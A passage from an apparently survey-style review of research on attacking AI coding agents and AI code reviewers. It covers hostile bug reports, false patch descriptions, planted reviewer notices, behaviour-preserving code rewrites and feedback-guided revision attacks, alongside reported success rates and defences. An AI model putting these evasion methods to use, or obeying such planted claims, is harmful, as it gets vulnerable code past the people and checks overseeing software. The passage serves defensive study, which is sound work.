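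|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 55.3% | 63.5% | 52.5% | 83% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 72.9% | 54.0% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R | 67.3% | 64.1% | 48.5% | 76% |

The last column shows attack success divided by the share of bugs fixed from hostile reports. Its values of 74–83% fall within the 71–91% that Chen and colleagues found, so the two studies agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. GPT-5-Mini fixed more bugs when the reports were hostile, perhaps because the attackers' detailed instructions also helped it fix the real bug.

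### How far to trust the success rates

SWEADV kept a hostile report only if it had already misled another agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a report failed, the attacking model received feedback and tried again. The 48.5–54.0% figures therefore cover only reports that had worked at least once, and a first draft would probably be less effective. An attacker can test reports the same way on any capable agent, so the figures are a reasonable guide to careful attackers, but a poor one to casual attackers who skip this step.

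Trad and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.5 on the 206 reports that had led all three models to insert the flaw, and 85.4% of them led it to do the same. They suggest that better coding models might be easier to fool because they follow instructions more closely. This test can't establish that, because the other three models had inserted the flaw in every one of these cases and Opus 4.5 resisted slightly more often. Even if Opus 4.5 had resisted all the remaining reports, it would still have failed on about 23% of the full benchmark. These results don't cover the newest models.

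Trad and colleagues also reran SWExploit's attack on their three models and got success rates of only 18.8–26.4%. These rates are a weak basis for ranking the two attacks, because SWExploit tunes each report to a particular agent and the published material contained the hostile reports for only one of the five kinds of flaw, so they had to reconstruct the rest.

Nobody knows how often this happens outside the laboratory. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments and found 43 attacks on other people's agents. Most were attempts to steal secrets or get an agent to do the attacker a favour. They looked only for text that GitHub hides from human readers, so their count excludes false requirements written in visible text.

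### Screening the report

A filter that screens the bug report can stop the attack before the agent starts. Przymus and colleagues tested several ready-made filters on the 51 reports. Meta's Prompt Guard models, which check for injected instructions, caught 3, IBM's Granite Guardian caught 5, and Meta's Llama Guard caught none. These filters check for manipulation or harmful content, but a hostile bug report can look like an ordinary request for a code change.

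OpenAI's o4-mini, a general model, did better when the researchers asked it whether a report looked suspicious. It caught 24 of the 51 (47%), including 22 of the 38 that aimed at a security flaw, and flagged 3 of 100 genuine reports from the requests project. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, caught half as many and flagged 34 of the 100 genuine reports, which would make it useless in practice.

The main problem with the o4-mini filter is that it misses half of the malicious reports. Przymus and colleagues emphasise that an attacker can generate a report for about 0.03 cents, while the check costs about 0.3 cents and an agent run costs 87 cents. But at 0.3 cents each, it is still affordable to check every report.

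SWEADV's results come as accuracy and F1, which need some care. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are hostile) with recall (the share of hostile items that the filter flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Chen and colleagues' results show why both accuracy and F1 are useful. They tested a harmful-content detector on equal numbers of hostile and ordinary reports. Its accuracy was about 50%, the same as random guessing, but its F1 was zero because it caught practically none of the hostile reports.

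Accuracy and F1 both depend on the mix of cases. SWEADV has five hostile reports for every original one, so a filter that flagged everything would score 83% for accuracy and 91% for F1. That would beat all four model judges that Trad and colleagues tested on the reports, which averaged 62.3% and 70.9%. With that mix, the judges' averages correspond to catching about 55% of the hostile reports and wrongly flagging about 2% of the originals. These two rates are more useful than the accuracy figure, and they are close to what o4-mini achieved in the other study.

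The judges reached that level only with a prompt that listed warning signs, such as invented functions, weakened checks and behaviour hidden behind a setting. Without the list, their average accuracy was 44.5%.

### Scanning the patch, or judging both together

Trad and colleagues compared screening the report with checks made after the agent had written its patch.

| What the detector reads | Detector | Accuracy | F1 |
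|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Model judges, average | 62.3% | 70.9% |
| Patch | Static analysis tools, average | 39.4% | 37.0% |
| Patch and static warnings | Model judges, average | 55.4% | 61.8% |
| Report, patch and static warnings | Model judges, average | 65.9% | 72.4% |
| Report, patch and static warnings | Best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.8% | 82.3% |

The rows do not cover exactly the same cases, so gaps of a few points mean little. The static tools were clearly the weakest. Semgrep flagged 32–40% of the hostile patches that passed the tests, and Bandit flagged 10–13%. Semgrep did best when the flaw used a recognisably dangerous call, such as one that runs a command. It did much worse on flaws involving file paths or resource exhaustion, where the danger depends on context. In the study by Przymus and colleagues, GitHub's CodeQL flagged none of the 51 patches.

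Copilot's code review raised a security concern about 30 of those 51 patches (58%), but only one appeared in its most prominent comments. Others were in comments on individual files or in a section of low-confidence remarks that a reader has to open. A maintainer would therefore have to read everything and recognise which remarks matter to catch all 30. Adding Copilot to the o4-mini filter raised the total caught to 35 of 51 (69%).

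Models were only 3.6 percentage points more accurate on average when they judged the report and the patch together than when they read the report alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 66.0% to 75.8%, but GPT-4o fell from 61.1% to 54.6%, so seeing the patch seems to help only models that can make use of it.

Trad and colleagues sampled 600 cases in which a combined judge had cleared a hostile patch, and used another model to classify the judge's reasoning. In 359 cases, the judge had accepted the dangerous code as part of an ordinary fix or feature. In another 161, it had looked for an open statement of malicious intent and found none.

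Screening bug reports for malicious intent is a poor test because reports written without it can also lead to dangerous patches. Sajadi and colleagues found that SWE-agent introduced command injection and unsafe data loading while working from ordinary issues. It would be better to check whether the patch adds anything dangerous that fixing the bug doesn't require.

*Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) offers a related explanation. A reviewer who starts from the report adopts its interpretation of the problem and can then miss ways the patch departs from the report. The proposed system, RETRACE, first infers from the patch and surrounding code what problem the change appears to solve, then compares that with the report.

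This comparison should help when an agent strays from an honest report, but it could find no mismatch when the report is hostile. In the toy example, the reconstruction would mention an option for support staff, as the report does. The patch needs to be compared with a description of the bug written by someone other than the attacker.

A detector's accuracy on older attacks also says little about its accuracy on newer ones. Given only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 98.5% accurate on the older SWExploit reports but 66.0% accurate on the newer SWEADV set. The older set may have been easy partly because the rebuilt reports reused the same block of instructions for each kind of flaw.

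### What to require of a report before an agent acts on it

Automatically rewording a report does little good, because the false requirement remains in the new wording. When Chen and colleagues had a model rephrase the hostile reports, the share of correct patches containing the flaw fell only from 80% to 76% for one model and from 74% to 73% for another. It helps more to separate what the reporter observed, which a maintainer can check, from what the reporter wants done.

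| Part of the report | Requirement before the agent sees it |
|---|---|
| Steps and input that trigger the bug | They reproduce it on an unmodified copy of the program, in an isolated environment |
| Error messages and traces | The same ones appear in that run; the maintainer removes any that don't |
| Expected behaviour | The documentation, an existing test or a maintainer confirms it |
| Suggested cause or fix | The maintainer checks it against the code or leaves it out |
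| Any new option, hook, helper or setting | The reporter files it separately as a feature request, and a maintainer approves it |
| Any request to undo an earlier change | A maintainer checks whether that change was a security fix |
| Text that the web page does not display | The pipeline strips it |

The check in the second row applies directly to SWExploit and SWEADV, whose methods include false error traces about functions the project doesn't have. A clean run would not produce those errors. None of the three studies measured how many attacks this check would stop, and it does not address a false requirement that comes without a trace.

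Stripping hidden text takes little effort and works against the cruder attacks. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 real attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none succeeded after the researchers removed the hidden comments. But some projects use hidden comments to coordinate their own agents, and stripping removes those comments too.

Converting a bug report into a structured form makes the rest of the checking easier. *REAgent* (2026) describes a system in which one agent turns an issue into a fixed set of fields before another writes the patch. The fields include the software versions needed, the likely cause, the place to change, the change itself and the behaviour that should stay the same. A reviewer can check the patch against that last field. But the fields for the cause and the change could still contain a false requirement, so whoever fills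 them in should work from the code and the reproduced failure rather than copy the reporter's account.

Many maintainers don't have time for all this. A project can save some time by letting the agent start automatically only on reports from trusted contributors, an option Przymus and colleagues mention. Their two reviewers found that the hostile reports looked plausible at first glance, but that a person who looked further could have stopped most of them. Requests to undo security fixes were among the harder to recognise.

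The toy report takes little work to screen. The maintainer runs `show(-1)`, sees the private label and finds the code comment that allows only the first three labels to be shown. The agent's task then becomes "refuse every index outside 0 to 2". The maintainer sends the sentence about support tools to the support team, who can say they have none.

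## Reviewing a patch whose description and comments may be false

Whoever writes a patch also writes its title, description, commit message and code comments. An attacker can therefore use framing, which means changing only this text and leaving the harmful lines unchanged.

Suppose the toy program now has the complete fix, which refuses every index outside 0 to 2, and an attacker proposes this patch:

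```diff
 def show(i):
-    if not 0 <= i < PUBLIC:
+    if i >= PUBLIC:
         raise IndexError("no such label")
     return LABELS[i]
```

The patch makes `show(-1)` return the private label again. If the description just names the changed file, the reviewer has only the code to judge. The attacker could instead write that the lower limit is redundant because every caller already rejects negative numbers. The code is the same in both cases, so a reviewer that consistently rejects the patch with the first description and approves it with the second is responding to the description.

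### False evidence and instructions

Framing persuades the reviewer with false evidence, whereas prompt injection gives the reviewer an instruction. A reviewer can check a claim such as "every caller rejects negative numbers" by searching for the callers. A sentence telling the reviewer to approve the patch makes no claim to check, and the reviewer should ignore it whatever the code looks like. But a reviewer can't ignore descriptions altogether, because honest authors use them to explain things that the diff doesn't show. A model trained not to follow instructions in a patch may therefore still believe false claims in it.

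Attackers can mix persuasion with prompt injection. In March 2026, Cloudflare's security team found a script on the company's hosting platform that contained thousands of lines of notices to AI reviewers in several languages. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) calls this prompt injection, but the notice it reproduces mostly asserts that the code is legitimate and harmless, which is persuasion. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested a comment that describes a fictitious security audit and then tells the reviewer not to report the flaw.

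### Which claims change the verdict

In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) compared the widest range of claims. They reversed 150 real security fixes and wrote 15 different descriptions for each reversal, making 2,250 pull requests. They kept the 1,062 that at least one of two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, had wrongly approved. Eight AI reviewers, including those two, then judged each of these requests once. The reviewers could search the repository and read its files, but their prompt did not mention security.

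The 15 descriptions include versions of these claims:

| Claim | In the toy patch | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted safety | Every caller already rejects negative numbers | Search for the callers |
| Prior approval | The maintainers agreed to this change last month | Find the discussion and see who took part |
| Authority | The change follows the security team's advice | Ask the security team |
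| Urgency | Customers are locked out until this is merged | Even if true, it has no bearing on whether the flaw is there |
| Volume | This is one of ten small clean-ups | Compare the list with the diff |

Claims worked best when the reviewer could not check them. When the description cited an earlier approval or a need to stay compatible with other software, the weaker reviewers refused fewer than 35% of the patches. Claims that the diff contradicted were less effective. For example, requests that hid the change in a long list of harmless edits often failed because the diff did not contain those edits, which GPT-5.4-nano frequently noticed.

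Urgent patch descriptions had no consistent effect. Grok Code Fast refused 10% of the patches that came with an emotional appeal about suffering customers, while DeepSeek V4-Flash refused 80%. The three strongest reviewers, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5, refused roughly 70% or more with every type of description.

GLM-5 did worst when the description claimed prior approval. Of the code changes it approved with that description, it rejected over 80% when they came with other descriptions. Some of these reversals could be chance, because GLM-5 rejected most patches anyway and saw each request only once. The weaker reviewers' refusal rates differed greatly between descriptions, which is better evidence of persuasion.

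As with the Minnesota patches, a refusal doesn't prove that the reviewer found the flaw. Melo and colleagues therefore report a refusal rate, the share of hostile patches rejected, and a security reason rate, which counts only rejections that identify the underlying exploit. For use-after-free flaws, the security reason rate was 30% for Opus 4.7 and 20% for GPT-5.5, although both refused most of these patches. Reviewers often described the memory error correctly, which is still useful to a maintainer, but didn't explain how somebody could exploit it. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) introduces a benchmark that separates these cases more finely by scoring the verdict, the named vulnerability and the supporting evidence from the repository.

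The evidence on whether claims of authority sway AI reviewers is mixed. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) gives an example in which a model marked code as wrong, then marked the same code as correct after the researchers added a claim of authority. All the models in that study were highly susceptible to superficial changes of this kind, and larger models were not reliably better. SC Media describes a demonstration in which Manifold Security forged a trusted developer's name and email address in Git, and a Claude-based reviewer approved malicious code. The demonstration shows that a forged identity can get malicious code approved, but not how often this happens.

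False assurances seem to be more dangerous than false alarms. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested eleven model configurations on pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one fixed, with notes that appeared to come from a static analyser. Some notes falsely stated that a missing check was present (false assurances), and others that an existing check was missing (false alarms). False assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. These figures may not apply to claims made by a patch's author rather than a tool.

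### Revising the description until the reviewer approves

Mitropoulos and colleagues have expanded and retitled their study of reverted security fixes. The first version reported success rates of 35% against GitHub Copilot and 88% against Claude Code. The current version, *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), covers Claude Code and CodeRabbit, a commercial review service. The researchers reintroduced 33 known vulnerabilities into copies of 20 real projects that use one of these reviewers. They let Claude Code read files, use Git and search the web, but not run the program.

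Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 patches and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16 when the description only named the changed files. CodeRabbit approved the other three because of a bug in its own pipeline, and it rejected all three when the researchers simulated a fix.

The researchers then added ready-made claims that an expert had written the code, that it was correct, or that it did something other than what it did. Across 264 tests, these claims turned a rejection into an approval only once, and CodeRabbit rejected that patch in all five repeat reviews. Some claims made approval less likely. Claude Code approved one patch with a plain description but rejected it when the description falsely promised a security improvement. In another review, it wrote that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments".

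Descriptions written for the particular patch did far better. A language model wrote a technical argument for each change, and the reviewers approved 15 of the 33 patches at the first attempt. For the other 18, the model read the rejection and revised its argument, up to ten times. The reviewers had approved 32 of the 33 patches after these revisions. For Strapi, a tool for managing website content, the description included a formal proof that bypassing the access check was impossible, and Claude Code gave the patch ten out of ten for security.

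CodeRabbit's feedback also revealed how it had checked the code. In one case, it had searched a file for a function that makes text safe to display. The attacking model then put the function's name in a comment, the search matched it, and CodeRabbit approved the patch even though the program still displayed unsafe text. A maintainer who sees a search result cited as evidence should check that it points to code that runs.

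The one patch that never passed restored a call to `eval()`, which runs text as code. CodeRabbit flagged the call every time, regardless of how it was described in the patch.

### Two studies that found little effect

Thornton wrote 100 programs of roughly 15 to 60 lines, each with one vulnerability, and prepared versions of each that differed only in their comments. Eight models produced 9,366 verdicts, and no model's verdicts showed a statistically significant change when the comments falsely claimed that the code was safe. More elaborate comments, with named reviewers, long harmless explanations or references to security standards, worked no better.

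Those elaborate comments appeared on only 30 of the programs, and the commercial models found about 98% of the flaws in those programs when there were no comments. The flaws may have been too obvious to explain away. Scoring could also have hidden some of the effect, because a response counted as a detection if it contained a keyword for the vulnerability. A model that repeated a comment's denial of SQL injection could therefore score as having found it. Thornton checked 14 responses to the elaborate comments and found one such case, but that sample is too small to rule out a larger problem.

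Cloudflare then inserted similar notices into 100 scripts it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive. It ran seven unnamed models in 18,400 calls. Most of the scripts were for phishing or disguising network traffic, so the models had to recognise abuse rather than find accidental flaws.

One model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67% when a script contained 20 notices. Another model's rate rose from 65% to 75% with 20 notices and to 91% with 1,000, presumably because so many assurances looked suspicious. The test included no harmless scripts, so the increase may reflect a greater tendency to flag anything with odd comments rather than better detection.

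Cloudflare's headline finding is that detection fell to 53% when the notices made up less than 1% of a file, compared with 67% for the original scripts. But a few comments are a tiny share of a large file and a sizeable share of a small one, and the models already did badly on large files. They detected only 17.6% of the original scripts over 3 MB. Cloudflare's breakdown by file size allows a fairer comparison:

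| File size | Scripts | No notices | 1 notice | 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |
| All, weighted by number of scripts | 100 | 66.8% | 65.1% | 66.9% |

With the same mix of files, 20 notices made no difference to the average, so most of the fall to 53% probably reflects which files had such a low share of comments. The notices may have helped slightly in the largest files, but file size mattered much more. Most of the text in those files was ordinary library code, which hides the harmful part but contains no claims about it. Some scripts were also too long for the models to read in full.

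### Separating persuasion from failure to see the flaw

When a reviewer approves a flawed patch with a false description, the description may have misled it, or it may have been unable to detect the flaw even without the description. To find out which, a tester can submit the same code with and without the false claims and count how often each pair of verdicts occurs. The table gives these counts for Llama 3.3, one of the models Thornton tested, and for the 33 patches that Alexopoulos and colleagues used.

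| Verdicts on the same flawed code | Llama 3.3, fixed comments | Claude Code and CodeRabbit, revised descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Caught with and without the claims | 60 | 1 |
| Caught only without the claims | 12 | 28 |
| Caught only with the claims | 11 | 0 |
| Missed both times | 17 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 33 |

Llama 3.3 missed 29 flaws when the comments were false, but it missed 17 of those without the comments too, so the attacker's success rate is below 29%. The comments coincided with 12 new misses and 11 new detections, about the split that chance would produce if the text had no effect. Thornton applies McNemar's test, which uses only these changed verdicts and calculates the probability of such a split if changes in either direction were equally likely. Under the standard prompt, the eight models together lost 48 detections and gained 53.

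In the other column, 28 verdicts changed in the attacker's favour and none changed the other way. However, the attacker had up to 11 attempts and stopped after the first approval, so a reviewer whose verdicts vary at random would eventually approve something. To control for this, Alexopoulos and colleagues resubmitted each of the 29 rejected patches ten times with its plain description, and only four ever passed.

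They also tested whether more drafts alone would have been enough for the attacker. For each of the 17 patches that had passed only after revision, a model wrote ten new descriptions without seeing any feedback. Seven of the patches passed with at least one of their new descriptions, but none of the approvals held up in all five repeat reviews. The feedback from earlier rejections had helped the attacker.

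A test on flawed code alone can still mislead, because a reviewer that flags everything will catch every flaw. Alexopoulos and colleagues asked six models about 497 source files, some vulnerable and some already fixed. They used five framings, ranging from an assurance that the code had no bugs to a warning that it had one. With neutral wording, five of the models flagged at least 88% of the fixed files. In a manual check of 240 of these alerts, 75% were false alarms and the rest identified other real bugs.

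Harmless patches should therefore go through the same pair of reviews. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models identical code while changing the author's reputation, the wording of the task or the result of an earlier scan. Reassuring text usually reduced correct detections and false alarms by almost the same amount, so the models flagged less code but were no worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

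For example, suppose a claim cuts a reviewer's alarms from 80 to 50 per 100 flawed patches and from 60 to 30 per 100 harmless ones. The gap between the two rates stays at 20 points, so the reviewer's ability to distinguish the two groups hasn't changed. But the attacker still benefits, because 30 more of every 100 flawed patches get through.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Code under review | Attempts per version | Did the prompt ask about security? |
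|---|---|---|---|
| Alexopoulos and colleagues, attack trials | Patches to 20 real projects | Up to 11, with feedback | Depended on the project |
| Melo and colleagues | Patches that had fooled a weaker model | 1 | No |
| Thornton | Short synthetic programs | 1 | Yes |
| Cloudflare | Whole scripts, up to 6.3 MB | 1 | It asked about malicious code |

The attacker's ability to revise claims explains much of the disagreement. Alexopoulos and colleagues used the same patches and reviewers throughout, and their attacks almost never succeeded with fixed claims but almost always did with revised ones. Thornton's result agrees with the finding on fixed claims but doesn't address revision, because none of his comments changed in response to a verdict. An attacker who can run a copy of the reviewer can make these revisions in private for under $2 per attempt.

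Melo and colleagues' refusal rates are low partly because they discarded 1,188 requests that both small models had rejected. If one of those models refused 35% of the remaining 1,062, it would have refused about 69% of the full set. The published rates are useful for comparing reviewers on difficult cases, but they understate how often a reviewer would refuse an unselected patch. The benchmark also has no version with a plain description, so it can compare claims with one another but can't measure how much any claim adds.

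The reviewer's prompt also affects its verdict. Shahriar and colleagues found that rewording the task shifted verdicts more than changing the patch author's reputation or the earlier scan result. Thornton explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, while Melo and colleagues asked only for a review, which probably made their reviewers more likely to accept an ordinary engineering reason for removing a check. Maintainers can change the prompt, which patch authors normally can't do.

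False claims are also easier to refute in short programs. A 30-line program usually contains everything needed to refute a comment, whereas checking a claim about callers or another library in a real project requires a search. This fits Melo and colleagues' results, where claims that the diff itself contradicted were the least successful.

Model age and size explain less of the variation in results than one might expect. In Melo and colleagues' tests, the strongest reviewers resisted fixed descriptions much better than the weaker ones, but in Thornton's tests, weaker models were no more susceptible to comments than stronger ones. Claude Code also resisted fixed claims but approved every patch once the claims were revised. The newest models that Melo and colleagues tested date from April 2026, and Gong and colleagues have since rerun text attacks on newer reviewers.

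### Checking the claims separately

Warning a reviewer about false claims doesn't reliably help. Shahriar and colleagues forged author details and an earlier scan report, which suppressed up to 97% of previously detected vulnerabilities. Telling the model to ignore such context did not stop the attack. Liu and Gao tried several ways of wording and presenting the analyser's notes, but the wording that worked best in their first tests failed on new code.

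Adding a separate model call worked better. It checked each note against the code and showed the reviewer which notes were false before the reviewer gave its verdict. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points when the notes gave false assurances, and did not reduce it when the notes were true. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant.

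For pull requests, Melo and colleagues likewise recommend listing the claims in the description and testing each one against the code, the tests, the project's history or an independent source. In the toy patch, the claim to check is that every caller rejects negative numbers. Checking it requires finding every caller and confirming that each one does. If the function is part of a public library, programs outside the repository can call it too, so searching the repository could not establish the claim.

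A more drastic option is to remove the text. When Alexopoulos and colleagues removed the descriptions, commit messages and comments, the reviewers approved only the four patches that had already passed with a plain description.

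## Reviewing code that was reshaped to win approval

A project can strip comments and descriptions before review, but it has to leave the code, which the attacker also wrote. To get a flaw past the reviewer, the attacker can rewrite the code so that it looks different but does exactly the same thing, hoping the reviewer no longer spots the flaw. Or they can fix whatever the reviewer flagged and leave another route to the same harm.

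### Edits that leave the behaviour unchanged

These two versions of the toy function behave identically for every whole number:

```python
def show(i):
    if i >= PUBLIC:
        raise IndexError("no such label")
    return LABELS[i]

def pick(number):
    if number < PUBLIC:
        chosen = LABELS[number]
        return chosen
    raise IndexError("no such label")
```

Both programs return the private label for −1, so a reviewer that rejects one should reject the other. This property, called semantic invariance, means that if f(x) is the verdict on program x, then f(x′) = f(x) whenever x′ behaves like x on every input. A language model works from the text of the code, so nothing guarantees that its verdicts will have this property.

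Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, tested six models on 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions. They used four kinds of edit: renaming a variable, adding a comment, adding a compiler directive that has no effect (in two forms), and adding a branch that can never run. Each edit included a short string of characters that an automated search had found to make a small open model call vulnerable functions harmless. The researchers reused these strings on the other models.

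Their main measure is complete resistance, the share of the vulnerabilities a model found in the original code that it still found under all five variants, each tried separately.

| Model | Vulnerabilities found in original code | Complete resistance | False alarms on harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 0.3% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 22.4% | 0.6% | 11.0% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 5.0% | 70.0% |
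| StarCoder2 15B | 99.0% | 12.3% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 13.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 56.0% | 54.4% |

GPT-5-mini did far better than the rest, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless functions, so few projects could use it to decide what to merge. Its high false-positive rate can't fully explain its resistance, because CodeAstra flagged even more harmless functions and still lost 95% of its detections.

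Most of the effect came from the optimised strings. In one comparison, random characters in a comment changed 13% of verdicts, while the optimised string changed 92%. These strings often look unnatural, so a person or a style checker might notice them. A pipeline can also strip comments and unused directives. Renamed variables and dead branches are harder to remove, and they changed 11% and 18% of GPT-5-mini's correct detections, respectively.

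Sun and colleagues also tested harmless functions, and whenever a model had correctly called one harmless, it still did so after the edits. They take this as evidence that the edits specifically hide vulnerabilities, but edits that pushed every verdict towards "harmless" would produce the same result. Testing whether the edits also removed false alarms would have been more informative.

The functions came without the rest of their programs, so the researchers could compile many of them but not run them. This matters little for a comment or a branch that never runs, but more for edits to working code. *AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to apply 19 kinds of rewrite meant to preserve behaviour. About 97% of the results compiled and 92% passed their unit tests. One of the paper's examples adds an empty case for 0, with no `break`, to a `switch` statement, so the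 program now runs the next case's code when the value is 0. If a rewrite accidentally removes the vulnerability, a verdict of "harmless" is correct, but a study that doesn't run the code will count that verdict as a successful attack.

Edits can mislead a model even if nobody has tuned them to. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied 26 kinds of rewrite, such as renaming variables and adding unused code, to 100 small programs from a standard test suite. The rewrites left the lines that caused each program's flaw unchanged, and two people checked that each program still behaved the same. The researchers scored ten models on whether they found the flaw and gave the right cause. The average score fell from 53 to 27 out of 100, or from 62 to 48 when the prompt named the type of flaw to look for.

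Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception. With the type of flaw named, its score rose from 51 to 58, and its answers showed that it had detected the rewriting. Oddly rewritten code can therefore attract scrutiny an attacker wants to avoid.

### Familiar code with a small deviation

A model can also misread code because it closely resembles something common. Bernstein, Beste and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know This Function*, give this example:

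```python
def is_vowel(c):
    return c in "aeioAEIOU"
```

The string that `is_vowel` checks against has no lower-case u, so `is_vowel("u")` returns false, but models tend to answer that it returns true. The researchers call this abstraction bias: the model recognises a familiar routine and predicts its usual behaviour without checking the details. An altered routine P′ is deceptive if it gives a different result from the usual routine P when run, but the model predicts the same result for both.

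An attacker can make other code depend on a result that the model gets wrong, so that the program takes a different branch from the one the model predicts. The model may then wrongly conclude that a safety check runs or that harmful code is unreachable.

In the main experiment, the researchers inserted ten altered routines into 50 short Python functions and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the output. The models were right 89% of the time on the original functions and 86% of the time when the added routine was the correct version. Accuracy fell to 17% with the altered version, so the alterations caused most of the drop, not the extra code.

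Replacing every name in the routine with random characters raised accuracy only from 12% to 19%, so misleading names weren't the main cause either. The altered routines still worked when translated into C, Rust and Go. A detailed warning about the attack, with an example, left average accuracy at 17%.

The ten routines had already fooled GPT-4o, and only 8–9% of the researchers' attempts to generate such a routine succeeded, so these results don't mean that models misread most familiar code. But an attacker needs only one routine that works, and can search for it in private.

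The three models are also old, and stronger reasoning models caught most of the original routines. But Bernstein and colleagues report, in slides for the 2026 NDSS security conference, that routines generated by a reasoning model cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 from 98% to 29%. They also tested the coding agents Cursor and GitHub Copilot, the latter running GPT-5, on 50 popular repositories. The attack succeeded up to 97% of the time, but the slides give no average.

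The agents could have run the code, but they often didn't because they were confident in their reading of it. A single test that calls `is_vowel` on all five vowels would expose the error. A project that relies on such tests should run them on every patch instead of letting the reviewer decide when to run them.

### Repairing what the reviewer objected to

A reviewer can reject a vulnerable patch and still name the wrong problem. In a separate test on real vulnerabilities and their fixes, Lu and colleagues found that 30% of the models' correct verdicts came with a wrong explanation. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified a function as vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a call to `sprintf`. The flaw was actually in a call to `strncpy`, which the model described as good practice. An honest developer who followed this advice would probably change the `sprintf` call and resubmit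 the patch with the flaw still in it.

An attacker can do the same on purpose, even when the reviewer's objection is right. Gong and colleagues studied this attack in October 2026 and named it AFCRA (Adaptive Feedback-guided Code Revision Attack). They used 159 public vulnerabilities from 132 repositories, covering 84 types of weakness and eight programming languages. Each had a PoC that worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the fixed one.

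In the main experiments, the attacker is an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 5. It opens a pull request that undoes the old security fix, with a neutral title and description. When the reviewer asks for changes, the attacker revises the code to meet the objection while trying to keep the flaw. A separate evaluator confirms that an exploit still works before the revision goes back to the reviewer. The reviewer starts each round in a fresh session, sees the code and the public discussion, and can run the program. The attack fails if the reviewer hasn't approved an exploitable version after five rounds.

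For comparison, the researchers ran three attacks that leave the working code unchanged. Two came from the studies of false descriptions by Alexopoulos and colleagues and by Melo and colleagues. The third came from *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), in which an attacker places a false safety claim in a code comment and revises it after each rejection.

| Attack | What changes between attempts | Success against Sonnet 5 | Success against GPT-5.5 |
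|---|---|---|---|
| AFCRA | Code | 33 of 159 (20.8%) | 25 of 159 (15.7%) |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Title and description, using feedback | 13 (8.2%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| Melo and colleagues | Description, in five separate requests | 7 (4.4%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| Wu and Nita-Rotaru | Code comment, using feedback | 2 (1.3%) | 2 (1.3%) |

AFCRA's advantage over each of the other attacks is statistically significant for both reviewers. The difference between the two reviewers is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals (15–28% for Sonnet 5 and 11–22% for GPT-5.5) overlap considerably.

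About ten of the 33 successes against Sonnet 5 came in the first round, before the attacker had any feedback. The other 23 came from the 149 patches the reviewer had initially rejected, so revision eventually worked on about 15% of those. The comment attack produced fewer approvals in five rounds than AFCRA's plain first submissions did in one. Each attack ran only once per vulnerability, so part of that gap could be chance, but the gap fits the earlier evidence that unsupported assurances can make a reviewer suspicious.

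### Why the text attacks did so much worse than before

Revising the descriptions got 32 of 33 patches approved in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, compared with 13 of 159 in the later study by Gong and colleagues. The later study's five-round limit probably doesn't explain the difference, because all 17 of the original successes against Claude Code needed at most four revisions. The reviewers in the later study used newer models and could run the program, which Claude Code could not do in the earlier one. They were also instructed to inspect every changed part independently. Gong and colleagues didn't test these differences separately, so it isn't clear which helped most.

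The comment attack's success rate fell even further. Wu and Nita-Rotaru had reported success rates above 90% on four vulnerability detectors, which used small specialised models or models no newer than GPT-4o and judged the code without running it. The attacker also had more attempts, since it could try ten kinds of comment and revise each up to five times, producing up to 60 versions.

### The file server

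One of the 159 cases is `send`, a Node.js package that serves files over the web. The server should return only files inside a chosen folder, but the vulnerable patch checked only that the requested path began with the same characters as the folder's path, so requests could reach neighbouring folders with similar names. The developers of plexus-utils made the same mistake.

The three text attacks tried to justify this check instead of changing it, and the reviewer rejected them all. The AFCRA attacker added the boundary check the reviewer had asked for, which required a separator after the folder's name in the path. The reviewer tested that the server refused some forbidden requests and still served ordinary files, then approved the patch. But the server still followed symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to files elsewhere.

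Suppose the served folder is `/site/public`. The last column shows a check that first follows any links and then compares the real file's location.

| Path after the server processes the request | File it would open | Original check | Boundary check | Check on the real file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/site/public/page.txt` | The same | Allows | Allows | Allows |
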